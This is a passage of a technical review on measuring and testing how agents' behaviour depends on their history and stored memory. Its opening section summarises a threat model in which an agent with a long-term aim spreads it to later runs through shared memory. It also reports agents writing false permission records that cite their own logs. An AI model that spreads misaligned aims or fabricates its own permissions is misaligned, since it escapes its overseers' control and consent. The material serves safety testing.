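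The harness also affects what information survives summarization. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the latest action and result alongside each summary, so a rule in the prompt remains. But a restriction that the user adds during the task disappears unless the summary includes it.

### Selection among stored memories

An agent used for a long time writes many notes but keeps only some. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 blog post, argues that this makes it difficult to test the agent in advance. Testers can build a memory bank as large as the one the agent will eventually have, but they can't easily reproduce the long process that determines which notes are kept.

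The argument has four premises:

- many runs of an agent share a lasting memory
- what a run reads there affects what it does and writes
- some notes, initially rare, are more likely than others to last or spread
- real use involves far more rounds of writing than testers can simulate.

Redwood is most concerned about an agent that occasionally forms a long-term aim, because that aim gives the agent a reason to pass it on to later runs.

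A simple model shows why the number of rounds matters. If one kind of note leaves 1 + s times as many successors per round as the others, then after n rounds

odds_n = odds_0 × (1 + s)^n.

Suppose the note starts as 1 in 10,000 notes and s is 0.05. Its share grows to about 0.1% after 50 rounds and 63% after 200. If a tester filled even a very large bank with typical early notes, this note would still make up only 1 in 10,000 of them.

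The first two premises have the most support. Assistants already share notes between conversations, and the experiments above show that notes change later behaviour. There is less evidence that the effect builds on itself. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the executor's log back into memory for three rounds, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in a control. But most of the harm was lost work, as the share of authorised requests carried out fell by 14.3 points relative to the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

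Some memories can be selected over others without any agent trying to spread them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store their highly rated episodes and retrieve similar ones to guide new decisions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that retaining memories based on reward in this way can preserve harmful ones and discard ones that matter for safety. How much this helps harmful notes persist in practice is an open question.

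The evidence on the last premise is mixed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) uses a constructed set of memories in place of one shaped by earlier use, and models gave unsafe answers much more often with it than without it. A constructed set can therefore expose a danger, but its builders had to choose which memories would have survived, and Redwood argues that they may choose wrongly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, which a 50-round test would have missed but a somewhat longer one caught.

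Redwood Research's argument is therefore strongest for deployments that run far longer than any practical simulation. It applies mainly to testing before release, because once the agent is in use, developers can inspect its real memory bank, as Redwood recommends.

Redwood called the risk speculative because nobody had yet seen a clear case of misaligned values spreading in this way. False permissions may spread this way sooner. An assistant that no longer stops to ask for permission will often finish faster, and if its memory keeps the episodes that went well, it may keep the false permission too.

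## Measuring how much of the past a trained policy uses

Two agents can receive the same history but rely on very different amounts of it. Researchers can estimate how much of its history a trained policy uses by looking for statistical links between its actions and its past, calculating how sensitive its outputs are to old inputs, or examining what its memory holds.

### Information shared with the past

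Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Dann and colleagues apply this measure to an agent's action, A_t, and its past. They write X_t for the current observation and Z_i for the observation, action and reward at step i, and estimate

M_1 = I(A_t; Z_{t−1} | X_t)
M_2 = I(A_t; Z_{t−2} | X_t, Z_{t−1})

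and so on. M_1 is the number of bits that the previous step adds to what the current observation already reveals about the action. M_2 is what the step before that adds to both. If every term is zero, the agent's actions depend only on the current observation, at least in the situations it meets.

The delivery robot at the crossing slows with probability 0.9 after a honk and 0.5 otherwise. If honks precede half of all crossings, an observer who doesn't know about them expects the robot to slow 70% of the time, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether it will slow. An observer who knows whether anyone honked has 0.73 bits of uncertainty on average. Knowing about the honk therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.15 bits.

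The calculation needs only a record of the agent's observations and actions, because frequencies in that record estimate the action probabilities. It therefore works on an agent whose network nobody can inspect, and Dann and colleagues suggest that it could apply to people and animals. They also prove that the sum M_1 + M_2 + … can't exceed log₂ K, where K is the smallest number of memory states that could produce the agent's behaviour. An agent with a total of 3 bits must have at least eight memory states. This is only a lower bound on the agent's memory, since it may store a great deal that never affects its actions.

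Dann and colleagues recorded 10,000 games from each of 49 Atari agents trained with DQN. Each network received the current screen and the three before it, so its memory was those three past screens. The agents' use of this memory varied sharply from game to game.

Dependence on longer histories is much harder to measure, because there are so many possible histories that most of those in a recording appear only once. Suppose the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. A history that appears once has only one recorded action after it, so the action looks perfectly predictable from the past. The estimated terms then add up to about 1 bit, although the true value is zero.

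To guard against such false alarms, Dann and colleagues replace the recorded actions with random ones drawn from the agent's overall action frequencies. They repeat the estimate 100 times and accept the original result only if it reaches the 95th percentile of the repeats. This test correctly rejects the result for the coin-tossing agent. But when every history is unique, an agent whose actions follow from its past gets about the same estimate as the coin-tossing agent, so the test can't detect its memory. The method also assumes a finite set of possible observations, which makes it hard to apply to continuous measurements.

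A network can also score zero while relying entirely on the past. In the earlier example of the rising number, the present screen predicts the agent's action perfectly even if the network uses only the previous screen. Recordings of normal behaviour can't reveal this kind of dependence, because the past and present are always consistent in them.

Pooling the recordings of agents with different fixed habits can cause the opposite error, a score above zero for agents that have no memory.

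### Sensitivity to past inputs

Gradients can reveal a dependence on the past even if the recordings never separate past from present, because they measure how the outputs would change if an old observation were slightly different. Temporal Range, which Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, introduced, turns these gradients into an average look-back distance:

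1. Take a window of T steps (32 in their experiments). For each output y_s and each earlier observation x_t, calculate the table of derivatives ∂y_s/∂x_t. Reduce it to one number, ‖J_{s,t}‖, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. Average these numbers over all later outputs in the window to get a weight for each observation:

   w_t = (1/(T − t)) × (‖J_{t+1,t}‖ + … + ‖J_{T,t}‖)

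3. Average the lags, T − t, using these weights:

   ρ̂ = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t

Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.8 at lags of 4, 3, 2 and 1 steps. They add up to 1, so the Temporal Range is

0.1 × 4 + 0 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

A tenth of the influence on this agent comes from the earliest observation, but the average lag of 1.4 doesn't show this. An agent with weights of 0.6 at lag 1 and 0.4 at lag 2 would have the same average while ignoring everything older. The full set of weights shows the difference, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues plot it for several tasks.

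Like Recall Density, Temporal Range measures only relative influence, but it also leaves out the current observation. A policy that depends almost entirely on the current observation and only slightly on the one from ten steps ago can therefore get the same score as a policy that doesn't use the current observation at all.

### What the calibration shows

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the measure on Copy-k, a task in which the agent must output the observation from k steps ago. They prove that a perfect copier has a Temporal Range of k, but the proof assumes that only the last output in the window is non-zero, whereas in the task the agent produces an output at every step.

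This matters because the formula measures each lag to the end of the window, not to the output that the observation affects. With an agent that copies at every step, an observation at lag ℓ affects only one of the ℓ outputs after it, so its weight is proportional to 1/ℓ. If ℓ is less than k, the copy falls outside the window and the weight is zero. The result is

ρ̂ = (T − k) / (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)).

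For k = 1 and a window of 32 steps, this gives 7.7 instead of 1. The table compares this formula's values with the measured ones. LEM is a recurrent network designed for long sequences, and LinOSS is a state-space model built from oscillating units.

| Steps back (k) | Perfect copier, by the formula | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
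| 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues claim, the scores generally rise with k, though not for the LSTM beyond k = 3. When k is small, the scores are far from k. The researchers attribute the overestimates for LEM and LinOSS to slowly changing components in their memory, but the formula explains much of the excess without assuming such components. The GRU copied almost perfectly at k = 1, with a return of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score of 8.4 is close to the predicted 7.7. In another version of the measure, which uses the largest gradient as the weight instead of the average, the formula predicts 16 for k = 1, and both LEM and the GRU scored 16.0.

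At k = 10, a perfect copier would score 18.4, so the GRU's score of 12.2 isn't a good match just because it is close to k. No network had a return above 0.52 at k = 10, so none was copying reliably, and k isn't a fair standard for how far back their outputs depended on the input. If each lag were measured to the output it affects (s − t), a perfect copier would score exactly k.

The same caution applies to CartPole. One passage in the paper gives look-back distances of about 1 for the GRU and 3 for LEM. Its results table gives 1.9 and 9.9, and a later passage agrees with the table.

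| Memory | CartPole | Positions hidden | Positions hidden, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| LEM | 9.9 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| LSTM | 9.6 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| LinOSS | 12.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |

According to the abstract, Temporal Range "remains small in fully observed control", but on CartPole it was small only for the GRU. All four networks played the standard game well, with returns of at least 0.91, so the differences in their Temporal Range scores reflect how they played rather than what the game required. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that networks draw on old screens they don't need. However, a steady dependence on just the previous observation gives a score of 7.7, so a score near 10 doesn't mean an agent looked ten steps back. The GRU's much lower score means nearly all of the measured influence came from the last few steps of the window. The standard deviation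 of that score (1.8) was almost as large as the score itself.

When researchers can't differentiate a policy, the paper suggests training a LEM network on the same task and measuring that network instead. The differences between networks also weaken this suggestion. For a GRU playing CartPole, the substitute would have given 9.9 instead of 1.9.

Gradients can miss strong dependence too, because they measure only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network stores the side on which it saw a treasure as x = −1 for left and x = 1 for right, and turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20x)). Switching the stored side almost always reverses its choice, but the gradient of that probability at x = 1 is only about 0.00000004.

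### Probing the memory state

A linear probe predicts a fact about the past, such as whether anyone honked, from a recorded memory state m. The prediction is Wm + b, and researchers fit W and b on some episodes and test them on others. High accuracy on the test episodes shows that the memory holds the fact in a form that a linear function can recover.

If a probe can read a fact from an agent's memory, that doesn't show that training put the fact there or that the policy uses it. Suppose a memory follows the fixed rule m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + x_t, where x_t is 1 for a honk and 0 for silence. Ten steps after a single honk, m_t is 0.35, whereas after continuous silence it is 0. A probe can distinguish the two cases perfectly, although nobody trained the memory and the policy may ignore it.

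In their Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the current screen alone. These did worse than the probes on the agent's memory, which suggests that the memory probes were reading the agent's plan rather than computing it. They had to edit the hidden state to show that the plan affected the agent's moves, because probes alone can't show causation. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) applies probes to language model agents to test whether a model's internal state just before an action reveals that it will soon need its memory. The paper treats its results as predictive rather than causal for the same reason.

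Low decoding accuracy is also ambiguous. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that a pilot or safety system sometimes takes over temporarily. The policy's memory keeps updating during an override, but on observations that result from steering the policy didn't choose. After an override, facts about the task were harder to decode from the memory, and the drone was more likely to collide once the policy regained control.

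The memory may have lost those facts, or it may have kept them in a form the probe couldn't read. The collisions are better evidence that the override mattered, but they don't show which change in the memory caused them. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the problem sustains itself, because altered actions change the flight path and therefore what enters the memory next.

### Extracting a finite-state machine

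A probe tests for one fact that the researcher has already thought of. Extraction instead tries to describe the whole memory as a finite-state machine, which is a list of memory states with rules for moving between them. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this in four steps:

1. They ran a trained policy and recorded its hidden states and the features it computed from each observation.
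2. They trained two small networks to compress these into codes made up of −1s, 0s and 1s, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. They inserted these networks into the policy, so that everything it remembered had to pass through a code. If its performance dropped, they retrained it to match the original action probabilities.
4. They ran the new policy, treated each memory code as a state with its own action, and recorded which observations led from one state to another. They then merged states that behaved identically.

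On three artificial tasks with known answers, the method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. For a perfect Pong policy, it reduced 373 states to three, one for each action. The current screen determined the next state regardless of the previous state, so this machine needed no memory of earlier screens. In Bowling and Freeway, the screen had no effect on the machine's actions. The Freeway agent always moved up. The Bowling agent followed a fixed sequence of actions and then repeated a loop, so its action depended only on the step number.

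Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argue that this final merging can hide how a policy works, because it combines states that arise in different situations. They started from the unmerged machine and looked for decision points, where the observation affects which state comes next. They then went through the decision points one at a time, removed all but the most common branch, and kept the change if the score held up.

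At the start of each point, one Pong machine chose one of three stored loops of actions based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When the researchers removed this choice, the agent still scored the maximum of 21. They compare the choice to that of a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

All seven Atari policies kept their scores after every decision point was removed, even though they then chose actions without using the screen. In Lunar Lander, which has random elements, one of the two machines kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

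For Pong, one machine can play from the screen alone and the other from its memory alone. Both are possible because these versions of the games were deterministic, so a policy that always plays the same way meets the same screens in the same order. The screen and the position in the sequence then carry the same information, as with the rising number. Extraction can show that either is enough for a perfect score, but not which one the original network would follow if the two no longer matched.

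### What redundant states reveal

Two states are redundant if they lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next. The network distinguishes between two kinds of history but never acts on the difference, so merging the states leaves behaviour unchanged.

If two states lead to different actions but merging them doesn't reduce the reward, the agent acts on a distinction that the task doesn't require. The three loops in Pong are an example, because the ball's position at the start of a point influences the agent's actions long afterwards. Such states are good candidates for unintended history-dependence, although the designers have to decide whether they wanted the distinction.

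Both conclusions hold only for the recorded situations. Two states can look equivalent because the agent never received the observation that would have distinguished them. Extraction also has to divide a continuous memory into a finite number of regions (*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, 2020), so it can miss differences within a region.

Some recent methods don't examine the network's memory. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a policy's observations and actions and trained a controller with few memory states to imitate the policy. Given an exact model of the task, researchers can calculate the controller's expected return, but they can only estimate the original network's return from simulations. In a drone task with 520,000 states, a controller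 with three memory states scored 0.58, compared with about 0.61 for the network.

This shows that a score of 0.58 on the drone task takes very little memory, but it doesn't show that the network used so little. In a harder problem, where one controller had to work in thousands of versions of an environment, the controller fell further behind the network. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues removed the limit on memory states, so there the network was using more memory than the limited controller had.

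### Amount of use and legitimacy of use

None of these measurements shows whether the designers intended the agent's dependence on its history. The robot that returns a block to its original tray has to remember that tray. If both trays are equally likely and it always chooses correctly, its past supplies 1 bit of information about its choice. Suppose a faulty robot instead chooses the tray according to whether a warehouse light was on when it lifted the block. If the light is on half the time, regardless of the original tray, the past again supplies 1 bit, and from the same time step. Both robots could have the same Temporal Range, a probe could read the relevant fact from either robot's memory, and the machines extracted from their policies could have the same number of states.

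Mutual information can separate them once somebody has written down the intended summary φ. Instead of conditioning only on the current observation, we can condition on the whole summary:

I(A_t; h_t | φ(h_t))

This value is zero exactly when the agent acts the same way after all the histories it encounters with the same summary. If φ consists of the current image and the original tray, the value is 0 bits for the working robot and 1 bit for the faulty one. The calculation is just as hard for long histories, and it requires a φ, which designers have rarely specified.

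These measures are also averages, so, like the average total variation distance, they can miss a dependence that is rare but strong. If honks precede 1 crossing in 100 instead of half of them, the information they supply falls from 0.15 bits to about 0.005. Koul and colleagues met a similar problem in Breakout, where the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. Their compressed memory reconstructed this rare situation poorly, so the agent didn't press the button and ran out of time. It scored at most 423, compared with 773 for the original network.

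One remedy is to measure dependence only where it is likely to matter. Dann and colleagues prove that their lower bound on memory still holds if researchers restrict the data to situations they can identify from the history and the current observation. If half of the crossings near a market follow a honk, an estimate from those crossings alone is again 0.15 bits. But researchers must first suspect that the dependence matters near the market, and they need enough recorded crossings there.

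## Testing for unintended dependence by changing the history

An agent's average use of its past includes uses its designers want. A history swap tests for the unwanted ones by keeping the present situation fixed, replacing the agent's history with another that has the same intended summary φ, and comparing the actions.

### The procedure

Take a coding agent that is about to submit a change to a program. Its designers don't want an earlier, unrelated task to affect whether it runs the tests first. A tester could check this in six steps:

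1. Write down φ and the behaviour to measure. Here φ is the current code and the user's instructions, and the behaviour is submitting without running the tests.
2. Collect histories that share this φ. In one, the agent's earlier task succeeded. In another, it failed.
3. Fix the present input, so that the agent finds the same request, files, date and remaining budget after either history.
4. Run the agent many times after each history, restoring the files each time, and record what it does.
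5. Compare the two distributions of actions, for example by their total variation distance.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons if there are more than two histories.

Some pairs should also differ in φ, so that the action ought to change. Otherwise, an agent that skipped the tests regardless of what it had read would pass this check.

Software engineers call this general approach metamorphic testing. It checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mortar, a tool that tests dialogue systems by editing conversations in ways that either preserve or alter their context. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) tests language model agents with seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and one that alters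 it as a control, but it changes the problem's wording rather than the history.

### Comparing the rates

Suppose the agent skips the tests in 24 of 200 runs after the first history and 40 of 200 after the second. The rates are 12% and 20%, or 16% for all the runs together. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.20 − 0.12) / √(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.2

This gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of tests if the history made no difference. The estimated total variation distance is 0.08. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points, so the effect could be trivial or serious.

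Now suppose the tester compared 50 histories with the first, and this one showed the largest difference. Even if none of the 50 had any effect, about two or three would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 50, so the p-value must be below 0.001, which corresponds to a z of about 3.3. The result falls well short of that. If the true rates are 12% and 20%, the tester needs about 720 runs per history for an 80% chance of passing the stricter threshold.

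A plan that needs fewer runs is to screen all 50 histories with a few runs each, then retest the five most suspicious on fresh runs with a threshold of 0.01. Fresh runs are essential because chance partly determines which histories look worst in the first round.

Estimated distances also tend to be too large. Two histories that both lead to the behaviour 16% of the time have a true distance of zero, but with 200 runs each the estimate averages about 0.03. The bias grows with the number of possible actions. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the labels that record which history each run had, recalculating the distance many times, and checking whether the original estimate is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

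Pairing the runs can provide more evidence without adding more runs. Suppose the 200 runs after each history came from 200 different coding tasks, with the agent trying each task once after each history. Suppose also that it skipped the tests after both histories on 16 tasks, after only the first on 8, and after only the second on 24. If the history made no difference, the 32 tasks where the two runs differed should split about evenly. The totals are still 24 and 40, but the p-value for such an uneven split is about 0.007. Using many tasks also allows a broader conclusion, since 200 runs of one task measure the effect only on that task.

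*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a closer form of pairing, in which a language model agent is replayed with a changed prompt but the same random numbers used to sample its words in the original run. Using this method for a history swap would remove most of the sampling noise. With two possible actions, the paired samples would differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the two action distributions, which is zero if the history has no effect. However, the tester has to control the sampling, and the environment may add its own randomness.

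### Five ways to change a history

| Change | What it tests | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate the history to the last m steps | Whether anything older affects the action | Missing content with a shorter input or a restarted memory |
| Shuffle the order of earlier events | Whether order matters when the content is the same | The effect of order with the effect of an impossible sequence |
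| Replace one part with other content of equal length | Whether that part matters | The loss of the old content with the arrival of the new |
| Add irrelevant filler | Whether length alone matters | Length with distraction by the filler |
| Transplant a memory state from another run | Whether memory carries the effect, and which part of it | A different past with a clash between memory and present |

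Truncating the history is easy, but it changes several things at once. In a language model, it removes content, shortens the input and makes more of the budget appear unused. Shuffling keeps the content and length, but the new sequence may describe events that couldn't have happened, as with the shuffled game frames that changed agents' later choices.

Replacing part of the history with something of equal length is the closest to a pure history swap, because deletion also changes the history's length. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten search results and replays a search agent from that logged point, with everything before it unchanged. It attributes any later difference to the missing document. But an agent that samples its actions may behave differently on a second run even with nothing deleted, and the deletion also shortens the list and moves the later results up. Putting another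 document of the same length in the gap would avoid the last two problems. The invented rounds of cooperation in the repeated games were a replacement of this kind.

The new content must leave φ unchanged, which is easy to get wrong. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small language models for the code. In one condition, the rest of the text was made up of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of this text, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11% and 21%. In shorter contexts where no statement gave the river a second code, models answered correctly at least 97% of the time. The conflicting statements caused most of the drop in accuracy, but a text with two codes for the river has no single right answer. The change in the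 model's output is therefore unintended history-dependence only if the designers have specified which code should count.

Filler separates the effect of length from that of content. The difference between a real history and a short one is the sum of two parts:

real − short = (filler − short) + (real − filler)

Part of a real history's effect comes from adding text of that length, and the rest comes from what the history contains. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, the first part was larger.

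This works only if the filler has no effect beyond its length, and results can depend heavily on which filler is used. When Liu added about 4,000 tokens to multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 59.1% to 57.5% with neutral text and to 36.0% with blank space. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used other questions as filler. When the target question was in the middle of the context, 76% of the wrong answers matched the correct answer to a filler question. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), padding that more than doubled the input length barely affected success. But that padding consisted of repeated stock sentences between markers that labelled it as irrelevant, so it was unusually easy to ignore. A tester should use at least two kinds of filler and be suspicious if the results differ.

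### Transplanting a memory state

In a transplant, the tester saves the memory state from one run and loads it into another run at the same situation. In a recurrent network, transplanting the whole state has the same effect as swapping the whole history. A transplant is more informative when it moves only part of the state, or when the agent also keeps notes or leaves traces in its environment. If the agent's behaviour follows the transplanted state rather than those notes or traces, the history is acting through its internal memory.

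G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, replaced part of the memory of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. A transformer stores numbers called keys and values for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and describe it, then to report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. Normally it correctly reported that nobody had. They then replaced the stored numbers for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The text of the answer stayed the same, but the model now reported that somebody else had written its beginning.

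This worked on all eight topics the researchers tried, but only when they made the replacement at certain points. Replacing the numbers at the first generated token worked on five of the eight. They also ran the test in reverse on five topics, giving the model a prewritten beginning and then transplanting numbers from a request that matched it. Before the transplant, the probability that the model reported a prewritten beginning was between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the topic. Afterwards it was 0.16 on one topic and below 0.01 on the other four. A transplant that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to make its reports wrong in one case and consistent with the transplanted request in the other, so effects in both directions are better evidence than either alone.

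*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes stricter checks for a network that predicts changes in an environment. The test alters the network's memory once, lets the network run on its own for 12 steps, and compares the result with a simulator's. The intended change must appear, everything else must stay the same, and the predicted events must be physically possible. A tester who transplants a policy's memory could add a similar, simple control by saving and reloading the agent's own state, which should change nothing.

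### When the edited history is unlike anything in training

An edited history may be so unusual that the network responds badly for that reason alone, so a changed action after an edit doesn't establish that the agent would act differently after two ordinary histories. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues met this problem when they rebuilt agents' memories at every step from only the last few observations. In standard CartPole, the current observation contains nearly everything an agent needs, but they report that cutting the history to that observation lowered performance. They think distribution shift is the likely reason. The agents had trained with their full history and had never had to act in the middle of an episode with a memory built from a single observation.

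The results for individual networks support this explanation, although the GRU lost nothing at any history length. LEM did best with four observations, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but averaged only 0.45 across all lengths. If missing information had been its only problem, every longer history would have done at least as well, since each contains the same four observations, and the average would have been at least 0.67. The LSTM did best with a single observation and worse, on average, with more. A tester who looked only at LEM's low scores might conclude that it plays CartPole by remembering old events, when part of the loss came from the way the test rebuilt its memory.

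The same confound has affected a debate about long inputs to language models. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. With essays as the filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. To rule out distraction, they hid the filler from the model's attention but numbered the remaining tokens as if the filler were still there. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone harms performance.

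Liu repeated the hiding procedure on the secret-code task and added the missing control, in which the same filler stayed visible. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% when it was hidden. Both inputs were equally long, so length can't explain the gap. The more likely cause is the long jump in position numbers, which never occurs in training. This result covers one simple task and a small model, and the comparison on multiple-choice questions stops at about 4,000 tokens. Length may still harm reasoning, as Du and colleagues claim, but results with hidden filler are poor evidence for that claim.

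Replacing a large language model's earlier turns with another model's can also change its action probabilities, even if the new turns mean the same thing. This follows from an experiment in which G. and Lindsey had five language models read answers to the same questions, written by themselves and by one another. Each model was most certain about the next word when it read its own answers. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The researchers describe a model as being "in an unfamiliar state" when somebody else has begun its response.

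*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested whether models could identify such edits. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, and it never denied writing its own. Some of the clues were software artifacts. One program added hidden tags to earlier messages when it reloaded a conversation, and removing the tags changed how often models denied writing those messages. Testers can guard against this by putting the original history through the same editing and reloading steps as the altered one. Models told only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone had replaced a turn, so testers can't rely on them to report a problem.

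One remedy is to train the model on edited histories so that they are familiar at test time. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia articles with the older text edited. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs from that text removed only 13% of the information it had contributed to predicting the next few hundred words. Predictions suffered much more when the researchers trained a model on ordinary text and made the same kind of deletion only at test time. Most of that damage must have come from the unfamiliar input, since the deletion removed little useful information.

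But retraining produces a different model, so the experiment shows which information a model could use without showing whether the original model depends on it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes adding a copy of each example, with most of its words removed, during a model's normal training. That makes later tests with edited inputs easier to interpret, provided that the designers deploy the model trained this way.

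### Matching histories that occur naturally

The other remedy is to use unedited histories. The tester records many ordinary rollouts and looks for pairs that reach the same situation by different routes, like the BattleShip games with the same shots in a different order. The tester then restores each run at that point with the memory the agent had, samples the next action many times, and compares the results. Both histories came from the agent's own play, so a difference in its actions between them can occur in use.

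The first limit is that exact matches may be very rare. Two camera images of the same crossing are never identical, and if the tester accepts approximate matches, the small differences between the images, rather than the history, might explain the change in action. An agent that always acts the same way in an environment without randomness may reach each situation by only one route.

If two natural histories lead to an identical present input, any difference in the action probabilities must come from the history. But natural histories differ in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which past event mattered. A delivery robot that heard a honk may also have travelled through busier streets and taken longer to reach the crossing. The tester can then make small edits, such as removing the honk from one history and adding it to the other. If both edits and the natural comparison indicate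 the same effect, that effect is less likely to be a reaction to strange input created by the editing.

Natural matching also misses whatever the agent rarely does. Suppose a situation arises in 1 of every 200 runs, and an event comes before it in 1 of every 100 of those. The tester will need about 20,000 runs on average to see the two together once. A simulator that can save and restore its state lets the tester easily sample 200 actions from that point, but all of them will follow the same history.

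### How many runs a rare pattern takes

If a pattern appears in a fraction f of histories, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. To meet it at least once with 95% probability, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

For a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 histories, this is about 30,000 runs. A test with 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including the pattern.

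The tester may also need to encounter the pattern more than once. If the pattern leads to the bad behaviour only 20% of the time, they occur together in about one in 50,000 runs, and the tester needs about 150,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing this. Recognising the behaviour as an effect of the history would take more runs, because the agent may occasionally behave the same way for other reasons.

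Directed search requires fewer runs because it produces suspicious histories more often than normal use does. If a search raises the frequency of the pattern from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The tester might begin with histories from past failures, alter them at random, and keep the alterations that change the agent's actions most.

The nearest published example for agents with long-term memory is *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which uses fuzzing, the automatic generation of many altered inputs to find failures. It keeps the history fixed and changes the question, the reverse of a history swap. One conversation records when Melanie went to a museum and when she went to a pottery workshop. The program changes a question about the museum into one about the workshop, and the agent fails if it still gives the museum date.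 In another test, the changed question mentions a model car, but the history doesn't show that the user ever started it, so the agent should reply that it can't tell. The right response follows from the history in both cases, so the program can check thousands of variants without a human judge. A search over histories could use the same method wherever φ is clear enough to check automatically.

Once a swap produces a clear difference, the tester can find the cause by replacing half of the remaining candidate events in each round. If only one of 1,024 earlier events matters, ten rounds are enough to isolate it. The method becomes slower and less reliable if several events have to occur together, because each half alone may then produce no difference.

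Directed search finds patterns that resemble the ones its designers thought of, or that produce small effects the search can follow to larger ones. A dependence that appears only when three unrelated events coincide produces no such small effects, so the search is likely to miss it. The share of failures in a directed search also isn't the failure rate in normal use, because the search oversamples histories that cause failures.

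A negative result therefore applies only to the situations, histories and behaviours tested, and to effects large enough to detect. If the coding agent had skipped its tests in 24 of 200 runs after each history, the 95% interval would still allow a difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction. If a pattern never appears in 30,000 runs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. The pattern could still occur up to 100 times a day in an agent that runs a million times a day. This bound assumes that the test runs were independent and drawn from the same kinds of history as real use. Repeating the same 300 tasks to reach 30,000 runs would not meet those assumptions.

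## Testing and limiting history dependence in deployed agents

A test that starts from an empty context covers only one of the memory states in which a deployed agent acts. The tested and deployed agents have the same weights, but on its hundredth step the deployed agent has 99 earlier actions and their results in its context. In its tenth session, it may have notes from the previous nine and files it changed during those sessions.

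Let d(m) be the share of its decisions that an agent makes in memory state m, and f(m) the rate at which it misbehaves there. Its overall rate in use is

Σ_m d(m) f(m).

An empty-context test estimates f only for empty memory. If an agent takes 200 steps per task, only the first step, or 0.5% of its decisions, is made in that state. If it misbehaves on 0.1% of first steps and 2% of later ones, the test would give a misbehavior rate of 0.1%, while the rate in use would be about 2%.

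### Safety over long conversations

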